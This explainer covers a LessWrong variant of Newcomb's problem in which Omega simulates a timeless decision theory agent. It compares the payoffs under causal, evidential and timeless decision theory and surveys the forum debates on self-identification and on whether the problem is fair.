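# Newcomb's problem with a simulated timeless decision theory agent

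## What is the problem, and why does a timeless decision theory agent come out behind?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose among acts that lead to different results. One of its most disputed test cases is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in 2012 by a pseudonymous user, drnickbone, contains a variation on it. TDT is timeless decision theory, developed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A TDT agent collects a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, while an agent following the best-known rival theory collects a thousand. In drnickbone's variation, the TDT agent still collects a million, but agents following the older theories collect more.

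### Newcomb's problem and the two older theories

A reliable predictor, Omega, presents an agent with two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Omega has already predicted the agent's choice and put the million in box B only if it predicted one-boxing. Omega has since left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) asks the reader to imagine having watched a thousand such games, some with one-boxers and some with two-boxers, in which the predictor was right every time.

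Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Learning that it had left box A behind would be excellent news, because it would mean that box B is almost certainly full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper on TDT's successor, sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. An EDT agent then expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes.

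Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause, including the contents of box B. If box B is full with probability p, one-boxing yields p × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more, whatever p is. The CDT agent therefore two-boxes, and Omega, having foreseen this, has left box B empty. Defenders of CDT know that they end up poorer, but they answer that Omega has chosen to reward irrationality, much as an eccentric might pay people a million dollars to believe that the sky is green.

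EDT would look like the better theory if it didn't have a problem case of its own. Suppose that a certain gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while gum itself gives some protection. In Yudkowsky's figures, 89% of chewers with the gene die, compared with 99% of non-chewers with it. Without the gene, the rates are 8% and 11%. Chewing therefore lowers the risk of death whether or not someone has the gene. But deciding to chew is evidence of having the gene, so an EDT agent (at least on the simplest version of the theory) doesn't chew. Yudkowsky wanted one decision rule under which an agent would take only one box in Newcomb's problem and also chew the gum.

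### What a TDT agent takes itself to be choosing

The rule starts from an observation about calculators. Suppose one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both set to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who has not done the calculation, but has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, might give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each screen. Two working calculators that run the same calculation show the same answer, even though no signal passes between them. If the screens were independent, there would instead be a 25% chance of seeing the first number in Mongolia and the second on Neptune. Inspecting every circuit beforehand would not make the screens independent for someone who still had not done the calculation. Yudkowsky handles this by adding the unknown result of the calculation to the agent's causal map of the world, with an arrow running from it to each screen.

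He then treats the agent's decision in the same way. To decide is to run a computation, meaning a procedure with all its inputs filled in. Multiplication gives different answers for different numbers, but 678 × 987 has the same answer wherever anyone works it out. So if an agent's decision procedure runs twice on the same input, once in the agent's head and once in a simulation of the agent, the two decisions are linked and must come out the same. Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* states the resulting rule: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". An agent following this rule also treats its choice as settling what every other copy or simulation of the computation does.

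For each available act a, a TDT agent supposes that its computation outputs a and alters everything on the map downstream of that output, including what any simulation does. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability on this supposition, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. A CDT agent goes through much the same steps, but it alters only its own physical act instead of the computation's output, so it leaves the simulation's choice unchanged.

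Yudkowsky gives the example of Andy, an agent whose hardware permits exact copying. Andy arrives at 7 a.m. The experimenters copy him, run the copy through the experiment, and put $1,000,000 in box B only if the copy one-boxes. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. If his computation outputs "one-box", then the copy one-boxed, box B is full, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "two-box", then the copy two-boxed, box B is empty, and he gets $1,000. Andy therefore one-boxes. He doesn't consider getting $1,001,000, because that would require him and his copy to run the same computation and get different answers.

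Andy's choice at eight does not cause the copy's earlier choice. Both come from the same computation, whose answer Andy does not know until he has finished running it. Instead of a perfect copy, Omega could use a simpler calculation that provably gives the same answer as Andy, and Andy would treat it as linked to his own. By contrast, whether someone has a gene for throat abscesses does not depend on running anyone's reasoning, so the TDT agent can chew gum without worrying about the gene.

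### The two-box problem

In the ordinary problem, Omega predicts the choice of the agent who is about to choose. drnickbone changes whom Omega simulates. In the two-box problem, which is Problem 1 in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega sets out the usual boxes and announces that, before the agent entered the room, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Experience has shown that Omega is always truthful. Omega will not reveal what the simulated agent decided, but it put $1 million in box B if that agent one-boxed and nothing if it two-boxed. Box A contains $1,000 in either case. The agent in the room now makes its choice.

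The agent facing the boxes may follow any decision theory. Its theory doesn't affect what Omega puts in Box B, which depends only on what the simulated agent chose. In a later clarification, drnickbone stressed that Omega does not put in less money when it sees a TDT agent.

Suppose first that the agent in the room runs TDT. It hears that Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. The simulated agent heard the same announcement and ran the same computation, so their decisions are linked, and the agent in the room reasons as Andy does. If the computation outputs "two-box", the simulated agent two-boxed and only the $1,000 in box A is available. If it outputs "one-box", the simulated agent one-boxed and box B holds $1,000,000. The TDT agent therefore one-boxes and leaves with $1,000,000.

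It is tempting to object that the agent can now see what any reader can see, that box B must be full, and that it may as well pick up box A too. But that thought would be part of the computation. If it moved the TDT agent in the room to take both boxes, it would have moved the simulated agent as well, and box B would be empty. As long as the simulation really does run the same computation on the same input, a TDT agent cannot do better than $1,000,000. (Whether it could find some difference between itself and the simulation, and make use of it, is a further matter.)

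A causal decision theory (CDT) agent takes both boxes, because the contents of box B are already fixed and taking box A adds $1,000 either way. In the ordinary problem, this reasoning costs it the million because Omega predicts that it will take both. Here, Omega fills box B because it simulated a timeless decision theory (TDT) agent, which took only box B. The CDT agent therefore leaves with $1,001,000, and it doesn't need to consider how TDT agents reason.

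An EDT agent has to reconstruct the TDT agent's reasoning. It concludes that the simulated agent one-boxed and infers that box B contains the million. It then prefers to take both boxes, because learning that it took both would mean it gets $1,001,000, while learning that it took only box B would mean it gets $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT agents reason the same way in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where EDT favours taking both given that box B is full.

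This step assumes, though the post does not say so, that once the EDT agent has worked out what the simulation did, its own choice gives it no further evidence about box B. If the agent is slightly unsure of its reconstruction and thinks it reasons in roughly the same way as the simulated agent, its own two-boxing is weak evidence that the simulated agent two-boxed too. Let q₁ be the probability that box B is full given that the EDT agent one-boxes, and q₂ the probability given that it two-boxes. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q₁, and two-boxing $1,000,000 × q₂ + $1,000, so the agent will one-box if q₁ exceeds q₂ by more than 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. The post's result is correct for an EDT agent that is certain that the simulation one-boxed, since q₁ and q₂ are then both 1, but it is less robust than the result for CDT.

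With an Omega that makes no mistakes, and with that assumption in place, the payoffs are as follows.

| Theory the agent follows | Ordinary Newcomb's problem | Two-box problem |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes, gets $1,000 | takes both boxes, gets $1,001,000 |
| EDT | takes box B, gets $1,000,000 | takes both boxes, gets $1,001,000 |
| TDT | takes box B, gets $1,000,000 | takes box B, gets $1,000,000 |

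The bottom row does not change because the two-box problem is the same as Newcomb's problem for a TDT agent. For everyone else, another agent's choice has already determined what is in the box.

The TDT agent gets $1,000 less than the others when box A holds $1,000, but drnickbone points out that box A could hold any amount up to $1 million. If it holds $900,000, the TDT agent still prefers a million, so it one-boxes both in the simulation and in the room and gets $1,000,000. The CDT and EDT agents get $1,900,000. As the amount in box A approaches a million, their winnings approach twice those of the TDT agent. The larger sum also makes the EDT result more robust, since q₁ would now have to exceed q₂ by more than 0.9 for the EDT agent to one-box. If box A holds more than a million, the simulated TDT agent prefers it and two-boxes, so box B stays empty and all three agents get the same amount.

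If Omega simulated a CDT agent instead, CDT would not be at a similar disadvantage. As a commenter on the post noted, the simulated agent would two-box, box B would be empty, and every agent would get $1,000. In drnickbone's version, the other agents benefit from the simulated TDT agent's decision to take only box B.

### Why the result was awkward for TDT

Yudkowsky's paper describes an imaginary agent, Gloria, who knows how payoffs depend on the type of decision an agent makes and always makes the decision with the best payoff. He argued that no other agent can systematically outperform her on problems where the payoff depends on nothing else about the agent. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* presents TDT as the compact way to compute such behaviour, and credits it with solving 95% of the Newcomb-like problems Yudkowsky had seen in the literature. He also argued that a CDT or EDT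 agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. These claims rest on a standard of success he urged on defenders of CDT, which was to look at who ends up with the money and work out how to do that reliably.

By that standard, the two-box problem counts against TDT, and in the kind of situation where its supporters expected it to do best, when others can predict the agent or read its code. It is easy to invent a problem in which TDT agents lose. The post gives one called Discrimination, in which Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT and otherwise puts in the million. drnickbone dismisses that case as plainly unfair. The aim was to find a problem at least as fair as Newcomb's, in which the reward depends on which boxes the agent takes and not on how it chose them. The main dispute became whether the two-box problem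 meets that description.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, had already described a similar case in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients* post. It was a contest in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Omega supplies two programs running TDT and invites the player to submit a third. Mutual cooperation gives each program 5 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and its victim nothing. Each TDT program assigns equal probability to meeting its twin and meeting the newcomer. A newcomer running CDT will certainly defect, but the TDT program still cooperates, because cooperating brings it 2.5 on average and defecting brings it 1. The CDT newcomer then collects 6, where a TDT newcomer would have collected 5. Yudkowsky replied that a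 defender of TDT could place the case outside the class of problems the theory was built for, because the TDT programs respond to how the newcomer decides as well as to what it does. Newcomb's problem with a simulated TDT agent has only one simulation and one choice, which leaves a defender much less to object to. A commenter on drnickbone's post thought the new problems similar to Dai's but much simpler, and had no good answer to them.

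drnickbone ends the post with six questions. The first two are whether anyone had already found and solved such problems, and whether the analysis is right or overlooks some subtle reason for a TDT agent to choose differently. The third is whether a TDT agent that expected problems of this kind would want to turn itself into a CDT agent, which would be odd because TDT's selling point is that its agents don't need to rewrite themselves. The fourth is whether "an agent running TDT" refers to a single algorithm. If it doesn't, Omega's announcement is ambiguous, though Omega could fix that by publishing the simulated agent's source code. The fifth is about fairness, and drnickbone observes that a TDT supporter who accuses Omega of rewarding irrationality is making the same complaint that CDT theorists have made about Newcomb's problem. The last is whether agents are in practice more likely to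 meet problems like Newcomb's, where TDT does well, than problems like these.

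## Can the agent escape by working out that it is not the simulation?

A TDT agent one-boxes in the two-box problem because it treats its decision as linked to the simulated agent's. If it could show that the two decisions are separate, it could take both boxes and collect $1,001,000, as other agents do. Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* soon looked for ways to show this, though some doubted that the scenario made sense.

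### Does Omega have to run endless simulations?

A commenter called Davorak pointed out that Omega seems to contradict itself. Omega never lies, and it says that it has simulated an agent facing this same problem. The simulated agent must then have heard the same statement, which is true only if there was an even earlier simulation. The same applies to each earlier simulation, so either they go back without end or Omega lied in the first one.

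Omega doesn't need to run this series of simulations, because it only needs to know what the simulated agent chooses. It can describe the boxes, record the choice and stop. Nobody opens the simulated boxes, so Omega doesn't have to work out what should be in them, which was the only reason for a second simulation.

Omega is still lying when it makes the announcement to a simulation. One commenter was willing to accept this because Omega earned its reputation for honesty with real people, and nobody outside knows what it tells its simulations. But then an agent that might be a simulation can't trust the announcement. Changing the wording is simpler. The same commenter suggested that Omega could begin with "You may be one of my simulations. But if not, then...", which is true whether or not the listener is a simulation. Newcomb's problem needs a similar change if Omega predicts by simulating,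 because Omega tells the simulated agent that it has already filled the boxes when it is still finding out how to fill them.

The empty boxes also mean that the simulated agent's winnings can't be counted in TDT's favor, since an Omega that stops the simulation at the choice pays that agent nothing. If the simulated agent were paid, it and the real agent would each get $1,000,000 by one-boxing. Their total of $2,000,000 would be more than the $1,999,999 a CDT agent would get even if box A held $999,999.

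### The problem as a program

Another commenter wanted to see some mathematics. The result of the simulation is part of the very problem that Omega simulates, and a description in English can't guarantee that a problem of this kind has a solution. Someone else replied that it was easy to write the problem as a program, along these lines (1 means one-box and 2 means two-box):

```
def tdt_utility():
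    box_b = 1000000 if tdt(tdt_utility) == 1 else 0
    return box_b if tdt(tdt_utility) == 1 else box_b + 1000

def your_utility():
    box_b = 1000000 if tdt(tdt_utility) == 1 else 0
    return box_b if you(your_utility) == 1 else box_b + 1000
```

Here `tdt` and `you` are decision procedures. Each takes the text of a payoff program as input and returns 1 or 2 to maximize the program's payoff. In `tdt_utility`, the first call to `tdt` is Omega's simulation and the second is the TDT agent in the room. Both calls use the same procedure and input, so they return the same answer. The program pays $1,000,000 if that answer is 1 and $1,000 if it is 2. In `your_utility`, Omega runs the same simulation, but a different agent makes the choice. If that agent uses CDT, `you` can return 2, and the agent gets $1,001,000.

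`tdt` only has to read `tdt_utility` to find out what it pays. It doesn't have to run the program, which would call `tdt` again, and so on forever. LessWrong contributors had already written procedures that search through possible proofs for statements such as "if `tdt` returns 1, this program pays $1,000,000". According to the commenter, all of these procedures return 1 here. TDT had no complete mathematical definition at the time. The procedures that came with proofs that they stop and give the right answer were versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), a related theory that picks the best overall policy. So the problem is well defined for these UDT procedures, and probably for TDT if someone can write it down as a procedure that always stops.

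The code also shows how much depends on the input. One commenter assumed that Omega had simulated a TDT agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and told a real agent about it afterwards. The simulated agent would then have heard nothing about a simulation, so the two agents would have different inputs and their decisions wouldn't be linked. A TDT agent could one-box in the simulation, two-box in reality and leave with $1,001,000. Another commenter agreed about that case but said it avoided the hard part of drnickbone's problem, in which both agents hear the same announcement. There, a TDT agent can escape only by finding some other difference between itself and the simulation.

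### Two-boxing with proof

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, there may be no difference between the agent and the simulation for the agent to detect. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a predictor who never fails must be running a copy of the person it predicts. Someone could count the letters in a few names remembered from summer camp and take one box if the total is odd, so the predictor would need those memories too. The person at the boxes then can't tell whether they are the original or the copy, even by pinching themselves, because the copy does the same. Aaronson therefore recommended taking one box.

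In the two-box problem, Omega only has to simulate *some* TDT agent. The agent in the room may have different memories or a slightly different program from the simulated one, and it may be able to discover this. One commenter suggested examining the surroundings, for example by comparing the stars with old star maps or counting how often cosmic rays corrupt the agent's memory. But Omega has enough computing power to simulate almost any environment, and these games usually take place in a sealed room.

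In a follow-up post in May 2012, drnickbone had the agent compare programs instead. Under "strategy S", a TDT agent uses all its evidence to try to decide whether it is the simulated agent. It two-boxes if it can prove that it isn't, and one-boxes otherwise.

An agent could easily work out that it is not the simulation if Omega published the source code of the agent it simulated. The code would have to include that agent's exact state on entering the room: its beliefs and preferences, the theorems it had already proved, and any limits on its time and memory. The agent in the room compares this with its own code, which it can reconstruct by a standard programming trick if Omega doesn't supply it. Any mismatch proves that Omega simulated a different agent. The simulated agent, shown its own code, finds no mismatch and one-boxes, so box B is full for agents that do find one.

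### Alice and Bob

A commenter imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment in their code, which the computer ignores when it runs them. Each program's comment gives its name. Both programs can read their own code, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice.

If Alice is in the room, it finds that it exactly matches the simulation. Whatever it does now, the simulation did too, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If Bob is in the room, it finds that its comment differs from the simulation's, and it can work out that Alice one-boxed on finding an exact match. Because Bob's input is different from Alice's, Bob taking both boxes doesn't imply that Alice did, so Bob takes both and leaves with $1,001,000.

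Alice and Bob now play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs as in Wei Dai's contest. Each reads the other's code and finds a program identical to itself apart from a comment. This time they have the same input and run the same procedure on it, so they must make the same choice, and they cooperate.

Another commenter thought that this was cheating, because Bob reads the same code in both games and so should treat Alice as a twin both times or as a stranger both times. The reply was that Alice's situation has changed. Bob is reading Alice in both games, but Alice is reading herself in the two-box problem and Bob in the prisoner's dilemma. Identical procedures can give different answers when they face different problems, and the objector eventually accepted this.

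The answer works only if both programs describe the comparison without using the names. They could just as well note whose comment comes first in the alphabet, and then their inputs would differ again. They have a reason not to, because a rule under which Alice defects and Bob cooperates pays 6 and 0, an average of 3, while cooperation pays both of them 5. In the two-box problem, by contrast, using the comment costs Alice nothing and gains Bob $1,000.

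It is less clear that an agent like Bob still follows TDT. The rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* depends on the computation an agent implements, and Alice and Bob arguably implement the same one. A commenter described a TDT agent that converts every dollar amount into yen before deciding. That agent should still be able to prove that its choice matches the simulation's, and a comment in the code seems an even smaller difference. The follow-up post suggests avoiding this problem by treating strategy S itself as what all TDT agents share. Agents following S would then act differently when they have different evidence.

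### Where strategy S falls short

None of this helps Alice, who still gets $1,000,000 while Bob and a CDT agent get $1,001,000. Omega could have simulated any TDT program, so every TDT program loses in some version of the problem. drnickbone conceded that a problem tailored to one exact program is arguably unfair, but strategy S doesn't produce a program that does best in every version.

drnickbone also worried that agents that look for differences would end up cooperating only with their exact clones. The Alice and Bob example is reassuring about one simple game, but it is easy to make the game harder. Suppose that a lone defector gets 12 instead of 6. The rule under which Alice defects and Bob cooperates now pays an average of 6, which beats the 5 from mutual cooperation. An agent choosing a rule before knowing which program it would be might well prefer it. Bob, having read its own comment,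 knows that it would get nothing. Strategy S gives no advice about such cases, and drnickbone thought that it would take a formal analysis to find the best overall strategy when some TDT agents gain from separating their decisions and others don't.

The most damaging difficulty is that Omega doesn't have to publish the code. It can say that it picked the simulated agent at random from all possible TDT programs, using some stated set of probabilities. No TDT agent can then prove that it wasn't picked, so under strategy S they all one-box, and a CDT agent beats every one of them. It might seem that an agent with only a one-in-a-million chance of having been picked should take the risk and two-box. But every TDT program could reason that way, including the one that Omega did pick, and box B would be empty. (Omega can also draw from a population that includes agents of other kinds, which matters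 for whether the problem is fair.)

### Becoming a CDT agent, or refusing to be beaten

drnickbone had asked whether a TDT agent that expected such problems would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* answered that it wouldn't, because the simulated agent would do the same. It would then two-box, and the real agent would find only the $1,000 in box A.

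This assumes that the simulated agent can also rewrite itself. In Wei Dai's prisoner's dilemma contest, the TDT programs that Omega supplied could not modify themselves, which is partly why submitting a CDT program was advantageous. If the simulated agent in the two-box problem couldn't modify itself either, a real agent that could would gain by doing so. But an agent that knew about this difference could already prove that it wasn't the simulation. It could then follow strategy S and two-box while remaining a TDT agent, so it would still get the million the next time it faced the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

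The follow-up post also considers a TDT agent that two-boxes so that no rival does better. The agent might reason that if TDT agents always do at least as well as their rivals, they will eventually outnumber them, which will serve its goals in the long run. The simulated agent reasons the same way and two-boxes, so box B is empty and TDT and CDT agents both get $1,000. drnickbone didn't know what to make of this and remarked that it sounded like a rather unfriendly sort of AI.

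With the usual amounts, the TDT agent would give up $999,000 by two-boxing to wipe out a lead of $1,000. The trade looks less absurd if box A holds $900,000. Two-boxing then leaves both agents with $900,000, so the TDT agent gives up $100,000 to wipe out a lead of $900,000. An agent that cared enough about its rivals' winnings might accept that trade, but one that only wants as much money as possible will still one-box and take the million.

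## Is the problem fair?

Even if a TDT agent has no reliable way of getting $1,001,000, TDT's defenders can object that the comparison is unfair. Causal decision theorists made the same objection to Newcomb's problem long before TDT, and TDT's defenders rejected it. They therefore need a definition of fairness that excludes the two-box problem but not Newcomb's problem.

### Two tests of fairness

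drnickbone's test of fairness, that the reward should depend on what an agent chooses and not on how, also excludes rewards for its choices in other problems. Discrimination, where Omega leaves box B empty for TDT agents, fails the test. Since nothing a TDT agent decides will affect box B, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A CDT agent also takes both and gets $1,001,000. They acted alike, so the gap can't show that either theory gives bad advice.

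Yudkowsky had proposed a similar test in 2010. He calls a dilemma fair if doing worse than other agents on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. In his example of an unfair dilemma, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A in order to save her doesn't count, because the superintelligence can read the agent's reasoning. An agent able to rewrite itself would be wise to become an alphabetizer, but that is hardly a reason to think alphabetizing is rational. Yudkowsky also imagines a case equivalent to Discrimination, in which a predictor hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves box B empty for them whatever they do.

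To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky defines a class of "decision-determined" problems, in which no step in determining the payoff refers to anything about the agent except what sort of choice it makes in a decision it faces in that problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because Omega responds only to whether the agent one-boxes. (Nozick's original version doesn't, since his predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.) Yudkowsky thinks that CDT suits a narrower class, the "action-determined" problems, in which the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except acts it has already performed. He says that no agent can beat a CDT agent on these problems, and that TDT gives the same advice as CDT on them. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, because Omega responds to a choice the agent hasn't made yet.

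### Why the two-box problem seems to pass

In the two-box problem, the agent in the room only chooses between boxes that Omega has already filled. Once the simulated agent has one-boxed, the boxes hold the same sums for everyone, and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000, whatever decision theory they follow.

On this reading the problem is even action-determined, because Omega makes no prediction about the agent in the room. That would make it fairer than Newcomb's problem by a CDT theorist's standards. It would also be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that TDT agrees with CDT on action-determined problems.

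A TDT agent rejects this reading because it treats the simulated choice as its own. It therefore expects two-boxing to leave box B empty and pay $1,000. If the agent is right, two-boxing pays a TDT agent $1,000 and anyone else $1,001,000, and the problem fails both tests.

Records of past games can't show who is right, because they contain no TDT agents who two-boxed. Yudkowsky describes a similar difficulty with two vaccines. Everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was sick for a month. But people with a certain gene would recover from vaccine B in a day, and by coincidence none of them has tried it. The outcome therefore seems to depend only on the choice of vaccine, although it also depends on the gene. For this reason, Yudkowsky judges fairness by the mechanism that produces the payoffs. That works for the vaccines, but in the two-box problem everyone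 already knows the mechanism. They disagree about what would have been in box B if a TDT agent had chosen differently, which is also what CDT and TDT disagree about.

Gloria, Yudkowsky's imaginary agent who always makes the decision with the best payoff, doesn't resolve this. She works from a table of payoffs that applies to every agent. In that table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the simulated agent did, so she two-boxes. If Omega had simulated her instead of a TDT agent, box B would be empty and everyone would get at most $1,000. No one would outperform Gloria, as Yudkowsky promised, but she would get $999,000 less than a TDT agent gets in the original problem.

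### The case for calling it unfair

The first comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* objected that anyone can defeat a decision theory by writing its name into the problem. In effect, Omega tells TDT agents that they can't have the contents of both boxes and tells everyone else that both boxes are full. Another commenter suggested treating a problem as unfair if Omega simulates a particular decision theory rather than the particular agent in the room. But the same commenter noted that Omega might run a computation equivalent to TDT without naming it, and that it might be impossible to tell.

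Other commenters pointed to a difference in what the agents know. A CDT agent that hears Omega's announcement learns that it isn't the simulated agent. The theory a TDT agent follows, rather than anything it decides, prevents it from concluding this. One commenter said that a TDT agent may in effect have to decide twice, first in the simulation and then in the room, while other agents decide only once. This objection is better than the one about names because it distinguishes the two-box problem from Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, if Omega predicts by simulation, every agent has the same reason to wonder whether it is the simulated one.

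A third proposal tested fairness with a coin toss. Suppose an agent lets a coin decide, and Omega can predict the coin perfectly. The problem is fair if each choice pays the same as when the agent reaches it by its usual reasoning. The two-box problem seems to fail this test, since a TDT agent whose coin came up "two-box" could get $1,001,000 if the simulated agent reasoned in the usual way and one-boxed. But the commenter who made the proposal soon withdrew it because it doesn't work for the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player may respond to how the agent decides.

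### When Omega might simulate either agent

A modified version of the problem no longer singles out TDT. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. As before, Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B only if the simulated agent one-boxed. Omega doesn't say how the coin landed. Omega is now equally likely to have simulated either kind of agent.

The simulated CDT agent two-boxes, so box B is empty after heads. After tails, its contents depend on what TDT agents do. If they one-box, a TDT agent in the room gets 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000 on average. If they two-box, box B is empty either way and the agent gets $1,000. It therefore one-boxes. A CDT agent in the room takes both boxes and gets 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. (One comment in the discussion gives $500,500 for the CDT agent, but box A adds $1,000 however the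 coin lands.)

CDT agents still do better, though their result is less favorable than before. The table shows an agent's average winnings when all agents who follow the same theory, including the simulated one, make the same choice.

| What followers of the agent's theory do | The other theory's followers one-box | The other theory's followers two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
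| Two-box | $501,000 | $1,000 |

In both columns, an agent is $499,000 better off if followers of its own theory one-box. A commenter concluded that the CDT agent simply makes a mistake that happens to cost it less than it costs the TDT agent. By this accounting, CDT's two-boxing costs a CDT agent $499,000 and a TDT agent $500,000.

A CDT agent would reply that it can't change what the simulated agent did. Another commenter thought the CDT agent might still one-box if it suspected it was inside the simulation and wanted the agent outside to have the money. If every CDT agent did that, agents following either theory would get $1,000,000 and CDT's lead would disappear. The result therefore assumes that the CDT agent believes it is outside the simulation.

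The coin doesn't have to be fair. Let box A hold *a* dollars and box B hold *b* dollars when it is full. Let *p* be the probability that the simulated agent runs TDT, and *r* the probability that it runs some other theory and one-boxes. A TDT agent expects (*p* + *r*)*b* from one-boxing and *rb* + *a* from two-boxing. It one-boxes if the first is larger, which means that

*a* < *pb*.

If Omega simulated some other agent that one-boxes, box B is full whatever the TDT agent does, so that possibility doesn't affect the TDT agent's choice. With $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B, a TDT agent one-boxes if the probability that Omega simulated a TDT agent is greater than 1 in 1,000.

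Suppose Omega simulates a TDT agent two times in a thousand and a CDT agent the other 998 times. A TDT agent gets $2,000 on average by one-boxing, compared with $1,000 if TDT agents two-boxed. A CDT agent gets $3,000 on average. Since Omega almost always simulates a CDT agent, it is hard to call this problem rigged against TDT.

Wei Dai's prisoner's dilemma contest, known on LessWrong as "2TDT-1CDT", works in a similar way. A CDT agent takes advantage of TDT programs that cooperate because they have twins. drnickbone guessed that a player would do even better to submit a simple program that always defects. The lone defector has no twin, so its choice isn't linked to any other player's. In that respect the contest is closer to the original two-box problem than to the version with the coin, where CDT agents lose money because the simulated CDT agent two-boxes. Unlike in the original problem,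 however, the CDT agent in the contest gains at the TDT programs' expense.

### Comparing each theory on its own version

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another way to correct for unfairness. They defend functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, but accept that no theory can do best on every problem, since someone could, for example, pay a million dollars only to people who follow EDT. They claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT on fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the problem at hand. When they wrote, they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

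In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a game that resembles drnickbone's problems. Fiona follows FDT and Carl follows CDT. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think Fiona's result should be compared with Carl's result when the copy is of Carl, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

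The match for the two-box problem is the one where Omega simulates a CDT agent. A CDT agent gets only $1,000 there, so TDT wins this comparison by $999,000. The correction doesn't change the result in the version with a fair coin, because exchanging the two theories leaves that problem as it was, with CDT still $1,000 ahead. A defender of FDT could say that this version isn't fair either, because the outcome also depends on what another theory's followers do. That would be an awkward reply for Yudkowsky and Soares, who use games with several players to show FDT's advantages.

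### Doing the best one can

Another response is to accept that other agents do better than a TDT agent but deny that this matters. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined a version of Newcomb's problem in which CDT agents get a billion dollars for showing up. A TDT agent should still one-box and collect its million, even though it will end up with less than they do. The commenter used "unfair" for problems like this, in which winning as much as possible is different from winning more than anyone else.

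Two-boxers have long said something similar about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". The philosopher David Lewis argued in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" that such problems unfairly punish rational agents. The philosopher James Joyce imagined a two-boxer, Rachel, who admits she would like to be more like Irene, a one-boxer. Rachel wishes she had Irene's options, since Irene has a million dollars within reach, but she still thinks that taking the extra thousand is right for anyone.

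A TDT agent that sees a CDT agent leave with $1,001,000 could make the same argument as Rachel. Yudkowsky replied to Rachel that she only needs to be someone who one-boxes, for whatever reason, and doesn't need Irene's theory or anything else about her. But the TDT agent can't solve its problem by becoming a two-boxer, because the simulated agent would become one too.

Even a CDT theorist can accept this difference by considering what to advise beforehand. CDT itself recommends a binding promise to one-box in Newcomb's problem if the promise comes before Omega's prediction. But nobody who wanted TDT agents to be rich would advise all of them to promise to two-box before Omega runs its simulation in the two-box problem. TDT's supporters can therefore excuse its $1,000 deficit without excusing CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem, but they can no longer judge a theory only by whose followers end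 up with the most money.

### Whether winnings can decide the question

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that comparing agents' winnings can show which choice is rational. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives the example of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, the person shouldn't pay, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who they predict won't pay. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. Among agents in that position, those who follow CDT do far better, though FDT agents may do better over their whole lives because they face less blackmail. Schwarz allows that comparing whole lives makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational.

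Schwarz also objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness. An EDT theorist could say that an outcome depends on an act if the act is evidence for it, and by that standard EDT will often win. A CDT theorist would say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that there is no neutral definition on which FDT always wins. The two-box problem supports his conclusion, since whether it counts as fair depends on whether the simulated choice would change with the TDT agent's own.

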